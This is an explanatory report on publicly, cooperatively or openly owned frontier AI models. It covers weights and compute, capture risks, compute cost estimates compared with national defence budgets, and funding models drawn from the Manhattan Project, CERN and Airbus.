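# Public, Cooperative and Open-Source Ownership of Frontier AI, and the Problem of Capture

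## What public or commons ownership of a frontier model means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It can write software, translate, draft letters and help with research, and other firms build more specialised products on it. Private companies, mostly American or Chinese, develop nearly all frontier models. *European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026) cites a count of models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a scale that OpenAI's GPT-4 first reached in March 2023. By June 2025 there were 33, and only two were European, both from the French company Mistral. A growing number of scholars, foundations and politicians argue that the public should own at least some frontier models, through a state, a cooperative or an open community. The form of that ownership would depend on which parts of a model anyone can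 own.

### Weights and compute

A model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. In training, computers feed the function text and other data, compare its predictions with what came next, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. For a modern model, this takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Later rounds of training, on human ratings and worked problems, turn the text predictor into a usable assistant, and the final weights are stored in a file.

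Running a model, which engineers call inference, is separate from training it. Each time a user asks something, chips use the weights to compute an answer. The developer pays a large sum once to train each version, while somebody pays a small amount for every answer as long as the model stays in use.

Whoever holds the weights can run the model and change it. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can alter the model, raise the price or cut a customer off, but if it publishes them, it gives up those powers over copies that others download. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that within a week of the Chinese company DeepSeek publishing its R1 model in early 2025, users put more than 500 modified versions on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The American company Perplexity made a version without the original's censorship.

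Compute, meaning the chips, power and data centres, gives its owner a different kind of control, over who can train the next model and who can run the present one for many users. R1 has 671 billion weights, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, call weights on their own "inert". Often one organisation controls the weights and another controls the compute. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the weights, code and data of its OLMo model, but it trained the model on Google's machines. A state in that position would depend on the owner of the machines both to run its model and to train the next version, while a state with chips but no good weights of its own would be running other people's models.

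### Which parts can be a commons

Economists sort goods by whether they are rival, meaning one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable, meaning the owner can keep out people who have not paid or joined. Private goods, such as bread, are both rival and excludable, while public goods, such as street lighting, are neither. A subscription library is a club good because it is excludable but hardly rival. An ocean fishery is a common-pool resource because it is rival but hard to keep people out of.

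Released weights are close to a public good because one person's copy takes nothing from another's, and once the file is circulating, nobody can reliably keep people from getting it. A licence can still restrict how people use the weights, and Tan and colleagues point out that Meta attached restrictive and revocable terms to its widely used Llama models. Compute is different because an hour on a chip goes to one job or another, and the owner of the data centre decides which. Even a government-owned supercomputer needs a queue, a price or a committee to allocate its time. A model that a cooperative runs only for its members is a club good, at least until their requests exceed what the chips can handle.

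Using a frontier model requires both its weights and the chips to run them. Tan and colleagues prefer to call this combination an "impure public good" or a club good. They compare it to a lighthouse that ship owners finance through compulsory dues, and to a library of free books so large that readers have to hire a guide to find anything. In these comparisons, access depends on who collects the dues or employs the guides.

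A commons is a shared resource governed by rules that its users make and enforce. The political economist Elinor Ostrom drew her principles for governing commons largely from fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, where the danger is overuse. Model weights cannot be overused, but there is a danger that nobody will pay for the next model. So far, companies with their own reasons for releasing models have mostly paid for them. Tan and colleagues compared monthly downloads in May 2025 and found about 6 million for one of Meta's Llama models, 900,000 for Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and 29,000 for a version of OLMo.

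Datasets and software fit the idea of a commons better, because many people can each contribute a piece and the pieces cost little to store. Mozilla's Common Voice, an open collection of voice recordings, works this way. Compute fits worst because someone has to buy the chips before anyone can share them. Tarkowski and Sieker roughly follow this division when they list a "data commons" beside "public compute resources", although elsewhere in the same brief they want compute to be a commons too. In practice, a frontier AI commons is likely to consist of weights, data and code, and to run on somebody else's machines.

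### Three forms of ownership

In a private company, the baseline for comparison, shareholders own the model, investors and customers fund it, and managers and a board decide what it may do. Outsiders get a copy only if the company releases one. The alternatives differ from this baseline on ownership, funding, control and access, and they also differ from one another.

| | State or group of states | Cooperative | Open-source community |
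|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns | The public, through an agency or a jointly owned body | The members | The authors or a foundation, under a licence that lets others use and change the model |
| Who funds | Taxpayers, sometimes with user fees | Members, through capital and fees, perhaps with loans or grants | Companies, foundations, public grants, volunteers |
| Who decides | Ministers, legislators or an appointed board | Members, usually with one vote each, and the board they elect | Maintainers for the main version, each holder for their own copy |
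| Who can leave with a copy | Nobody, unless the state releases the weights | Members, if the cooperative's rules allow it | Anyone |

Actual projects combine forms of ownership. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public research institution, built the language model Alia on its own supercomputer, with openness as one of its aims. An international research collaboration trained the open model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. Cooperatives appear more often in lists of alternatives, such as the one in *Is Another AI Possible* (Rahman, 2025), than among the owners of existing large models.

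The last row of the table affects all the others. A contributor who loses an argument in an open-source project can fork the model, which means copying it and developing the copy independently. A citizen who dislikes what a state model does has a vote and a right to complain. A member of a cooperative has both of these and can also resign, but may leave with nothing.

### Degrees of publicness

Sieker and colleagues, writing for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, treat publicness as a matter of degree, and judge it by three characteristics. Public attributes concern access: whether anyone can use a thing, inspect it and connect other systems to it. Public functions concern purpose, such as education or civic participation, especially where the market leaves a gap. Public control means that the public oversees, funds or produces the thing, and it need not mean state ownership.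 From these the authors build a "gradient of publicness" with six levels, from least to most public:

1. Components that companies share, such as PyTorch, a software library that Meta released and the Linux Foundation now hosts.
2. Commercial platforms with a public purpose, such as Hugging Face.
3. Public computing centres, such as the European Union's AI Factories, which combine public and private money.
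4. Components that public or non-profit bodies provide as public goods, such as Common Voice.
5. Complete open systems on commercial compute, such as OLMo.
6. Complete systems with public data, models and compute, such as Alia.

The gradient is useful for seeing what a project lacks. OLMo, for example, would move up a level if it had public chips. But the gradient has some problems as a measure of ownership. Its authors call public control the minimum condition for publicness, yet the first two levels have little of it, so a place on the gradient does not make something public. The single scale also hides trade-offs. A public supercomputer scores moderate to high on control, but its openness is unclear unless the funder sets conditions for access, while OLMo scores high on openness and low on control of compute. The gradient also leaves out capability. Alia is at the top, although it was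 not among the models above the 10²⁵ threshold in mid-2025.

### A public option or a takeover

The term "public option" comes from the American health care debate, where it meant a government insurance plan that people could choose instead of a private one. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier applies it to models that the government funds and offers as a service, setting a baseline for price and quality while private models remain available. Nationalisation means that the state takes over an existing company, including its weights, staff and contracts. A public shareholding lies between the two. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public stake of 50 per cent in the leading American AI companies. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, prefer the public option and warn against confusing it with "sovereign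 AI", a slogan under which governments pay for domestic infrastructure without necessarily controlling it.

Governments have already partly adopted several of these arrangements. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, sort the programmes of nine governments into four approaches. A state can buy from private suppliers, fund networks of universities and research institutes, steer companies through state investment and favourable rules, as China does, or run its own service. The meaning of "nationalisation" has broadened accordingly. In an article by S. Yash Kalash, as summarised by the trade publication PYMNTS, the term covers equity stakes, subsidies, procurement and export controls, even without a takeover.

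The difference matters a good deal for safety because a public option adds one developer and governs only that developer's models. If its board refuses to train a dangerous ability into them, private competitors can still train it into theirs unless a law stops them. Nationalising the leading firms would bring their models under public control at once, but it would also remove the private rivals with which citizens could compare the state's performance.

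A public option disciplines private firms only if customers would switch to it. Sanders and Schneier admire Apertus, a Swiss model from public institutions, for its transparency and compliance with European law, but concede that it does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance. Sieker and colleagues respond to the same difficulty by arguing that governments should build alternatives to commercial systems rather than race them. This is in some tension with their call for at least one fully open model close to the frontier. Much of what is called public AI would not be a frontier model, and the arguments for it do not automatically apply to one.

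### Where the idea came from, and the dispute over it

Sitaraman and Parek cite a 2019 newspaper article, which Sitaraman co-wrote, as an example of the case for government-run public options in AI. The phrase "public AI" came later. The Public AI Network (2024), which campaigns for public AI infrastructure, credits the phrase to an essay that Schneier and Nathan Sanders published in *Foreign Policy* in June 2023. In a passage that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023) reproduced, they conceded that the US government was "by no means a perfect beacon of transparency", but thought it too risky to leave AI entirely to Silicon Valley. Later that year, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) defined public AI in *An Alternative to Regulation* as accessible models that public bodies fund, provide and govern.

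The Public AI Network's white paper of August 2024 set three requirements for public AI: affordable access for everyone, ultimate control by the public, and funding that keeps the results public permanently. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024), published a month later by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, used the term for two policies. One is publicly owned and operated infrastructure, from data centres to models, and the other is regulating private AI firms like railways and power companies, with rules against favouring some customers over others. *Policy 101*, by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir at Harvard's Ash Center, adopted this definition and added precedents such as ARPANET, the military research network that preceded the internet. The same few people recur across these papers, so their agreement counts for less than the number of papers might suggest.

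Advocates of public ownership argue first that a few firms control the models and much of the infrastructure, so a government that relies on them is exposed to their prices and their owners' politics. Sitaraman and Pascal give the example of Elon Musk, who withheld his Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian attack. They add that companies underinvest in work that has no paying customer, and that a state with its own engineers can better judge contractors' offers. Tan and colleagues argue that regulation would not be enough, because it can curb harm but cannot by itself guarantee anyone access.

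Lockwood (2024), who builds AI infrastructure and used to work in government supercomputing, argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that a state that trained its own frontier models would duplicate an enormous investment for little gain. He ridicules the Vanderbilt paper's hope for affordable, mission-driven staff, since leading AI researchers are not affordable anywhere. He also denies that the industry lacks competition, and observes that America's national laboratories have run successful supercomputers for decades by working with contractors. A determined government could decide to pay the salaries that researchers command, but his objection that no government is free of conflicts of interest is harder to resolve with money.

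Tan and colleagues respond to a similar objection, that public AI would be inefficient and prone to capture, by citing GPS, the internet, the Hubble telescope and CERN, the European physics laboratory. These examples are good evidence that public bodies can build difficult things, but weaker evidence about a public body whose product would determine which companies make money and what governments can do to their citizens.

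### Capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "regulation is acquired by the industry", which ensures that the rules work mainly to its benefit. Only the state can coerce, and firms want it to use that power to subsidize them, keep out new rivals, hinder substitute products and fix prices. They often succeed because a rule can be worth a great deal to each of a few firms while it costs each voter too little to be worth reading about.

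Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and they find his evidence thin. He showed, for instance, that in the early 1930s American states set tighter weight limits on trucks where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks threatened the railways most. But hauls also tended to be longer in sparsely populated states, where heavy trucks endangered fewer people, so sensible public policy could have produced the same pattern. The wave of American deregulation in the late 1970s did not fit the theory either. Capture is something to look for in each case, and Stigler's work does not justify assuming it.

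Capture, in the wider sense now common, is the steady diversion of a public or shared body from its stated purpose to the benefit of a narrow interest. Stigler's reasoning applies beyond regulators. He wrote of an industry "or other group of like-minded people" that uses the state for its own ends, and a state that owns a frontier model has more to offer such a group than a regulator does. It awards the contracts for chips, allocates computing time and decides what the model may do. A cloud supplier, a governing party, a security service or the developer's own staff could each want those decisions made for their benefit. Sanders and Schneier expect even a state that only holds shares to loosen the rules for the companies it has invested in, because it wants their value to rise.

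Open communities have no minister for firms to lobby, but firms can still profit from their work in ways the contributors did not intend. Tan and colleagues observe that volunteers' tools, tests and training techniques often enrich the closed laboratories that the volunteers hoped to counterbalance. Open licences permit this use, and it becomes capture only when the firms also begin to steer what the community builds.

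## What a frontier developer costs, measured against defence budgets

Compute is the largest item in a frontier developer's budget. The rest goes on staff and the other expenses of a large software company. Engineers often measure compute by the electrical power the chips can draw, and the biggest sites now approach a gigawatt, roughly the demand of 800,000 American homes.

### The parts of the bill

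Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the economics of AI, broke down spending at Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, and at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both Chinese companies published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
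| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including all other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | counted under staff | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic column is the least certain of the three because it rests on press reports of the company's own projections. It is also out of date. Anthropic has since published accounts for 2026 as part of its plan to go public, and they show a far larger company. Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Compute and infrastructure accounted for $9.9 billion of that, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. Another $2 billion was a non-cash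 charge for matching employees' donations. That leaves between $5 billion and $6 billion for the quarter's salaries, shares granted to staff, marketing and other expenses.

A public developer could not copy the share grants, so it would have to pay cash or recruit people willing to earn less. Lockwood's objection about the price of leading researchers applies here. Even a state that completely solved the salary problem would still have to pay more than half of the bill.

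A public body that trained a model comparable to Anthropic's and published the weights for others to run would still have to pay for most of the compute. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. At OpenAI, which has many more users, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts that share at roughly half in 2025.

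### One gigawatt, worked through

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre in the United States costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The up-front cost alone is about the size of the €35 billion budget that campaigners have proposed for a European "CERN for AI". To get an annual cost, one can spread the up-front cost over the years of use and add the running cost:

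annual cost = up-front cost / years of use + running cost

With five years of use, this gives $38 billion / 5 + $0.9 billion, or $8.5 billion a year.

The shortcut assigns buildings and chips the same lifetime and ignores the cost of the capital tied up in them. Epoch AI corrects both faults by giving servers and buildings separate lifetimes and multiplying each cost by a "capital recovery factor". This is the share of the price that an owner must earn back each year to recover the whole price, plus a return on the capital, by the end of the asset's life. For a return r and a life of n years, the factor is r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). It is 0.24 for servers and networking, which wear out quickly, and 0.13 for facilities.

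The total under this method is also $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $8.5 billion for a gigawatt. The shortcut gives the same figure by coincidence, because it overstates the cost by writing off buildings in five years and understates it by ignoring the return on capital. This total implies that the $38 billion consists of about $24 billion for servers and networking and $14 billion for buildings and connections. The servers then cost $5.8 billion a year, the buildings $1.8 billion and operation $0.9 billion.

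This calculation uses the return that investors expect from a computer services company, but governments can usually borrow more cheaply. A state that borrowed at 4 per cent, replaced its servers after five years and kept its buildings for twenty would pay about $7.4 billion a year for the same gigawatt. That is about an eighth less, but a badly managed construction project could easily use up the saving.

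The annual cost depends more on how long the chips stay useful than on the interest rate. Epoch AI calculates that it would rise to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years and fall to $7 billion if it lasted seven. A university might be content with seven-year-old chips, but a developer trying to stay at the frontier competes with rivals who replace theirs sooner, so its real cost is probably above $8.5 billion.

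Electricity is a small part of the total. On the same assumptions about price, cooling and utilisation, a gigawatt of chips consumes about 7 terawatt-hours a year and costs around $0.6 billion to power. If a European government paid twice the American price for electricity, its total annual costs would rise by about 7 per cent. Finding enough power is harder than paying for it. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts would be about half of France's national supply and 90 per cent of Britain's. Either country could host a few gigawatt-scale sites, but neither could match an American build-out without much more generating capacity.

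### A leading developer's year

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its power capacity over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026. At $8.5 billion a gigawatt, each developer's capacity would cost an owner between $43 billion and $51 billion a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the figure for 2025.

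The match is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI did not have 5 gigawatts in January. If its capacity grew evenly through the year, it averaged less than 4 gigawatts, and the company is paying roughly $13 billion per gigawatt per year. The same calculation for 2025, when OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing, gives nearly the same price. Part of the difference from $8.5 billion is presumably profit for the companies that rent out the hardware, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's half-year spending on property and equipment with the leases it had signed but not yet begun to use.

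Renting chips at short notice costs even more. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on the $5.0 billion it spent this way. According to its filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than the same capacity under its multi-year contracts. A state could rent at the going rate and start soon, or build and save perhaps a third, but building would require $38 billion per gigawatt at the start and a wait for construction.

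These figures allow rough budgets for two public developers. One is modest, with a gigawatt of its own and staff costs equal to Anthropic's in 2025. The other is the size of today's leaders.

| Annual cost | One-gigawatt developer | Leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | $8.5 billion | about $50 billion |
| Staff and everything else | about $3 billion | about $20 billion |
| Total | about $11.5 billion | about $70 billion |

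The total for a leading developer agrees with what the companies now spend. Anthropic's third-quarter operating expenses come to $70 billion at an annual rate. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reported that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter on revenue of about $10 billion, which implies costs of more than $80 billion a year.

Customers pay much of this. Anthropic's revenue in the quarter was $17.0 billion, so a public developer that sold its services as successfully would need little subsidy for its operations. If it did only as well as OpenAI, it would need a subsidy of more than $40 billion a year. A public model that was free or priced below cost would need an even larger subsidy for the same amount of use.

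### Beside the defence budgets

Defence spending is a natural measure of what a state can spend on something it considers vital. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes comparable estimates of military spending for most countries. The table compares the two budgets with SIPRI's figures for 2024, using Sweden as the smaller state.

| | Military spending, 2024 | One-gigawatt developer as a share | Leading developer as a share |
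|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $997 billion | 1% | 7% |
| Germany | $88.5 billion | 13% | 79% |
| United Kingdom | $81.8 billion | 14% | 86% |
| France | $64.7 billion | 18% | 108% |
| Sweden | $12.0 billion | 96% | 583% |

European defence budgets have grown since then. Germany planned about €108 billion for 2026, including money from its special fund for the armed forces, which lowers the German shares somewhat but doesn't change their order of magnitude. The US Congress has sometimes added enough to the defence budget in a single year to pay for a leading public developer. France would have to spend more on such a developer than it spent on its armed forces, including nuclear weapons. Even the modest version would cost Sweden nearly as much as it spent on defence.

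The comparison shows scale but is a poor guide to governments' willingness to spend. Most of a defence budget goes on wages, pensions, fuel and existing contracts, so no finance minister has $88.5 billion free to reallocate. Defence also has a political constituency that public AI lacks. But states have raised military spending very quickly when they felt threatened, and $11.5 billion is less than Germany added to its military spending in 2024. A government that saw dependence on American models as a similar threat could find the money for a gigawatt.

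The larger difficulty is that the cost keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, less than it now spends in a week. OpenAI internally forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, and 12 gigawatts would cost about $100 billion a year at the owner's price, more than any European member of NATO spent on defence in 2024. Defence ministries plan procurement over a decade or more, and legislatures have little experience approving programmes whose cost triples every year.

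Private developers have dealt with this by signing long-term contracts. According to Sacra, Anthropic has signed purchase agreements and leases worth about $895 billion. That is nearly as much as the United States spent on its armed forces in 2024, but the payments run to 2045. About half is due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. A parliament that votes money year by year would find it hard to sign such contracts, and without them it would have to buy on the expensive short-term market.

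### Existing public programmes

Governments have announced substantial AI spending, but the headline figures combine public money with private investment, and some of the money may never arrive. Very little of the public money would go towards a frontier model.

A US federal task force asked in January 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give academics computing time they cannot afford. A year later, the National Science Foundation started a pilot that relied heavily on gifts, with Nvidia offering $30 million worth of technology and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. The more ambitious Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and datasets into a platform for AI-driven science. The order provided no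 money, since only Congress can appropriate it. The next month, the department announced about $320 million for related projects, enough to pay for a one-gigawatt data centre for two weeks.

The European Union's figure is the largest. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. With current Nvidia systems, all five together would draw a little under a gigawatt. Companies are to provide most of the money. The Commission planned for the EU to pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, host countries to at least match that, and private consortia to pay the rest. The EU's share of the full €20 billion would be at most €3.4 billion. The private partners will want to sell computing time to recover their investment, so a gigafactory should not be counted as a public data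 centre.

Britain committed up to £2 billion of public money to compute in its roadmap of July 2025, including £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Two months later the government celebrated £31 billion of investment by American technology companies, about fifteen times as much, but the companies will own what they build. Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, which are of the same generation. That is more than 300 times as many.

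In March 2024, India's cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion, for the five-year IndiaAI Mission. Private companies supply the chips, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the cost for researchers and start-ups to rent them. This is a sensible way to spread a small budget over many users, but it leaves the state with little compute of its own.

The European, British and Indian sums, spread over five years and added to the American grants, come to roughly $3 billion of public money a year, even if the European host countries match the Union's share. That is about a third of what one gigawatt costs. The four programmes also divide the money among many research projects, most of them unrelated to training a frontier model. Public models such as Apertus and BLOOM cost far less, but neither matched the leading models of its time.

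### Following instead of leading

Supporters of public AI can reply that a public developer does not need to lead. It could wait for private companies to pay for finding out what works, then train a similar model for much less. How developers spend their research money partly supports this. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) distinguishes the final run, which produces the released model, from the earlier work of trying out ideas at small scale, generating artificial training data and training models that are never released.

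Denain and Wu compared each company's reported spending on research compute with an estimate of what it spent on the final training runs of its released models. They estimated the cost of a run by dividing its number of arithmetic operations by the speed that chips achieve in practice, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute, of which about $500 million, or 9.6 per cent, went to final runs. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai.

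A follower that could skip everything except the final training run would pay between a tenth and a quarter of what the leader paid for research compute. At Anthropic's current spending, that would be between $2.6 billion and $6 billion a year, assuming about two-thirds of its compute still goes on research and training. That is less than a tenth of France's defence budget.

A follower would have to pay at least the cost of a final run, but the two in the sample, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent far more than that. Both Chinese companies work some distance behind the frontier, so they should have been able to save on experiments and put a larger share of their compute into final runs. Z.ai's share was barely higher than OpenAI's. MiniMax's was about twice as high, but much of that comes from its Hailuo video models, whose cost is very uncertain. Without Hailuo, the estimate falls to about 12 per cent,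 which is a lower bound. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

Their total spending is better evidence for the supporters. Each company developed its models on a few hundred million dollars, which almost any European government could afford. But MiniMax may have had help. Anthropic disclosed that the company had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, a technique called distillation. A public agency that did this without permission would risk a lawsuit. The agency could legally start from an open-weight model instead, and the best of these trail the leading closed models by months rather than years. It would then depend on whoever released that model, most likely a Chinese company, to release the next one.

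The research bill also excludes the cost of serving users. OpenAI's spending in 2025 suggests that serving about a billion people cost it some $8 billion, or $8 each, so a country with 50 million users might have paid $400 million. That would be cheap for a public service, but people are using models for longer and more demanding work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to supply them is growing three- to fourfold. If the country's demand grew tenfold, its $400 million bill would rise to $4 billion within a year, less any savings from better chips and software.

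A public developer trying to catch up with the leading companies would need chips from the same market, and would enter it later. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year for one entire data centre and part of another. A public developer would be bidding against companies that can make such an offer within weeks.

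A follower that stays a fixed distance behind also faces rising costs. If the leaders' spending triples each year, final runs that cost $2.6 billion to $6 billion now will cost $8 billion to $18 billion next year. A follower one year behind could do this year's runs next year for somewhat less, because chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective annually, but its bill would triple the year after. This growth cannot go on for long at the present rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and calculates that they would need about 80 per cent within five years if they kept outgrowing the rest of the industry at the same pace. If the leaders ran short of chips before then, a follower's bill would rise more slowly, but the follower would face the same shortage.

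## Paying for a public developer from national and pooled budgets

A public developer with one gigawatt of chips would need about $11.5 billion a year, and one the size of today's leaders about $70 billion. A government could approve that money each year from its own budget, split the cost with other governments by treaty, or back a company that repays the money from sales. Governments have paid for large technical projects in all three ways. The arrangements differ in how easily a payer can stop paying and what it gets in return.

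### Annual votes: the Manhattan Project and Apollo

People who want a national AI project usually compare it to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. According to the US Congressional Research Service, in their most expensive years the Manhattan Project took about 1 per cent of federal spending and Apollo took 2.2 per cent. Each peaked at about 0.4 per cent of US GDP.

US federal spending is now around $7 trillion a year. One per cent of that is $70 billion, so the United States could run a leading public developer on the budget share that the Manhattan Project had. European countries would have to pool their budgets to do the same. At 0.4 per cent of GDP, Germany would have about $20 billion a year, enough for the one-gigawatt developer but well short of a leading one. At the same share, the whole European Union would have more than $80 billion.

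A legislature that funds a public developer annually can stop in any year. NASA's spending began to fall in 1967, two years before the first Moon landing, and in 1970 the agency cancelled the last three planned landings. Apollo reached the Moon anyway because NASA had already paid for most of the development work. A frontier developer never gets to that point, since each model needs more compute than the last. If a parliament halved the developer's budget, the developer would fall behind within a year or two.

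The Manhattan Project avoided this risk through secrecy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how the US government put a significant part of the money into a trust account hidden from the Cabinet, the Vice President and Congress. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists but had no say in decisions, and the United States denied them the bomb after the war. Secrecy protects a budget from the legislature only by removing the legislature's control over it, and democratic control is one of the main reasons to want a public developer.

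### Treaty contributions: CERN

CERN's member states divide its yearly budget of more than a billion Swiss francs roughly in proportion to national income. Germany pays about a fifth and Sweden about 2.5 per cent. If they paid the same shares of the cost of a leading AI developer, Germany would pay $14 billion a year and Sweden $1.75 billion, or about 15 per cent of what each spent on defence in 2024. The one-gigawatt version would cost Sweden less than $300 million.

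A treaty makes it harder for a government to stop paying. CERN's founding members committed to stay for at least seven years. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, though Spain later returned. The other members kept funding the laboratory.

In return, members' physicists can use the accelerators, their companies can compete for supply contracts, and CERN publishes its results for everyone. This bargain is easy to keep because no country loses money or security when a rival reads about the Higgs boson. Besides agreeing on who pays, the members of an AI laboratory would have to agree on who may run its models, a question CERN's treaty does little to answer, because a frontier model can be worth billions and can help its users break into computer networks.

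### Repayable aid: Airbus

Airbus began in the late 1960s so that European aircraft makers could compete with Boeing, which none of them could do alone. France and West Germany led the project, and their governments lent money to develop the aircraft. The manufacturers repaid the loans through a levy on each plane they sold, so if a plane sold badly, the governments lost some of their money. The United States spent years challenging this "launch aid" at the World Trade Organization as an unfair subsidy.

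Britain pulled out of Airbus in 1969 and rejoined ten years later. The project survived partly because a British company, Hawker Siddeley, stayed on to build the wings. The governments that funded Airbus got factories, skilled jobs and eventually shares in a profitable company, but Airbus did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003, more than thirty years after it started. An AI developer funded the same way would need paying customers sooner, before its first chips wore out.

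### A CERN for AI

The most detailed plan for a European developer comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) proposed a budget of €30–35 billion over three years, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) set out how the institution would function. About €25 billion would go on data centres. The EU, member governments and private partners would commit most of the budget in advance. The laboratory would also raise money from licences, corporate sponsorship of particular programmes and renting out spare chips.

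The founding members would be EU countries and their close economic partners, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Researchers would work at one central site, with one to five computing centres elsewhere. The plan does not name a host country.

Despite the name, the plan takes its research structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. ARPA gives each programme director wide freedom to hire and award grants, and closes the programme after a fixed term. In the European version, a candidate director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it before independent experts. Approved programmes would run for five to seven years. Some would pay universities and companies across Europe to study, for example, how to make models more reliable. Programmes with military uses, or those that need a large team to stay together, would be run in-house, often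 in secure buildings. The planned outputs include general-purpose models for sectors such as health care, specialised systems for managing power grids, and hardware that helps inspectors verify how others use AI chips.

A board of political representatives, one from each country, would appoint the executive director and approve major releases, with votes partly weighted by investment. Two panels of independent experts would advise the board, one checking that the laboratory kept to its mission and the other auditing its safety rules and advising on releases. Companies could advise but not vote. Petropoulos and colleagues chose politicians over scientists for the board because they expect governments to seek influence anyway and would rather have them do it openly. They also want to keep the board out of daily decisions, since members with power over programme funding might favour their own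 industries. Strategic and daily decisions will be hard to separate, because a strategic decision such as whether to scale up a model also determines whose researchers and suppliers get paid.

The laboratory would start by publishing its weights. If a model were too dangerous to publish, the laboratory would license the weights to vetted companies, and for the most dangerous models it would keep the weights and sell access. The authors think selling access could bring in more than the programmes cost. It would also give the laboratory a financial reason to judge its models too dangerous to publish, because it would earn nothing from weights it gave away.

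The authors recommend a "joint undertaking", an EU legal form for research partnerships between public bodies and companies, because it would be faster to set up than a new treaty. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that buys Europe's supercomputers, was working ten months after the Commission proposed it. A joint undertaking may set its own salaries, but EuroHPC adopted restrictive staff rules and had only 36 employees at the end of 2023. The authors also want members to make long commitments, as CERN's members do. The authors expect AI chips to last about four years, so the project would soon need more money after the first €35 billion.

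### An Airbus for AI

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) argues that CERN is the wrong template for a public AI developer because research consortia have little access to capital and weak incentives to make a product, and that this is why several publicly funded AI models have hardly any users. National champions struggle too. Mistral's chatbot, for example, had less than 4 per cent of the French market in July 2025.

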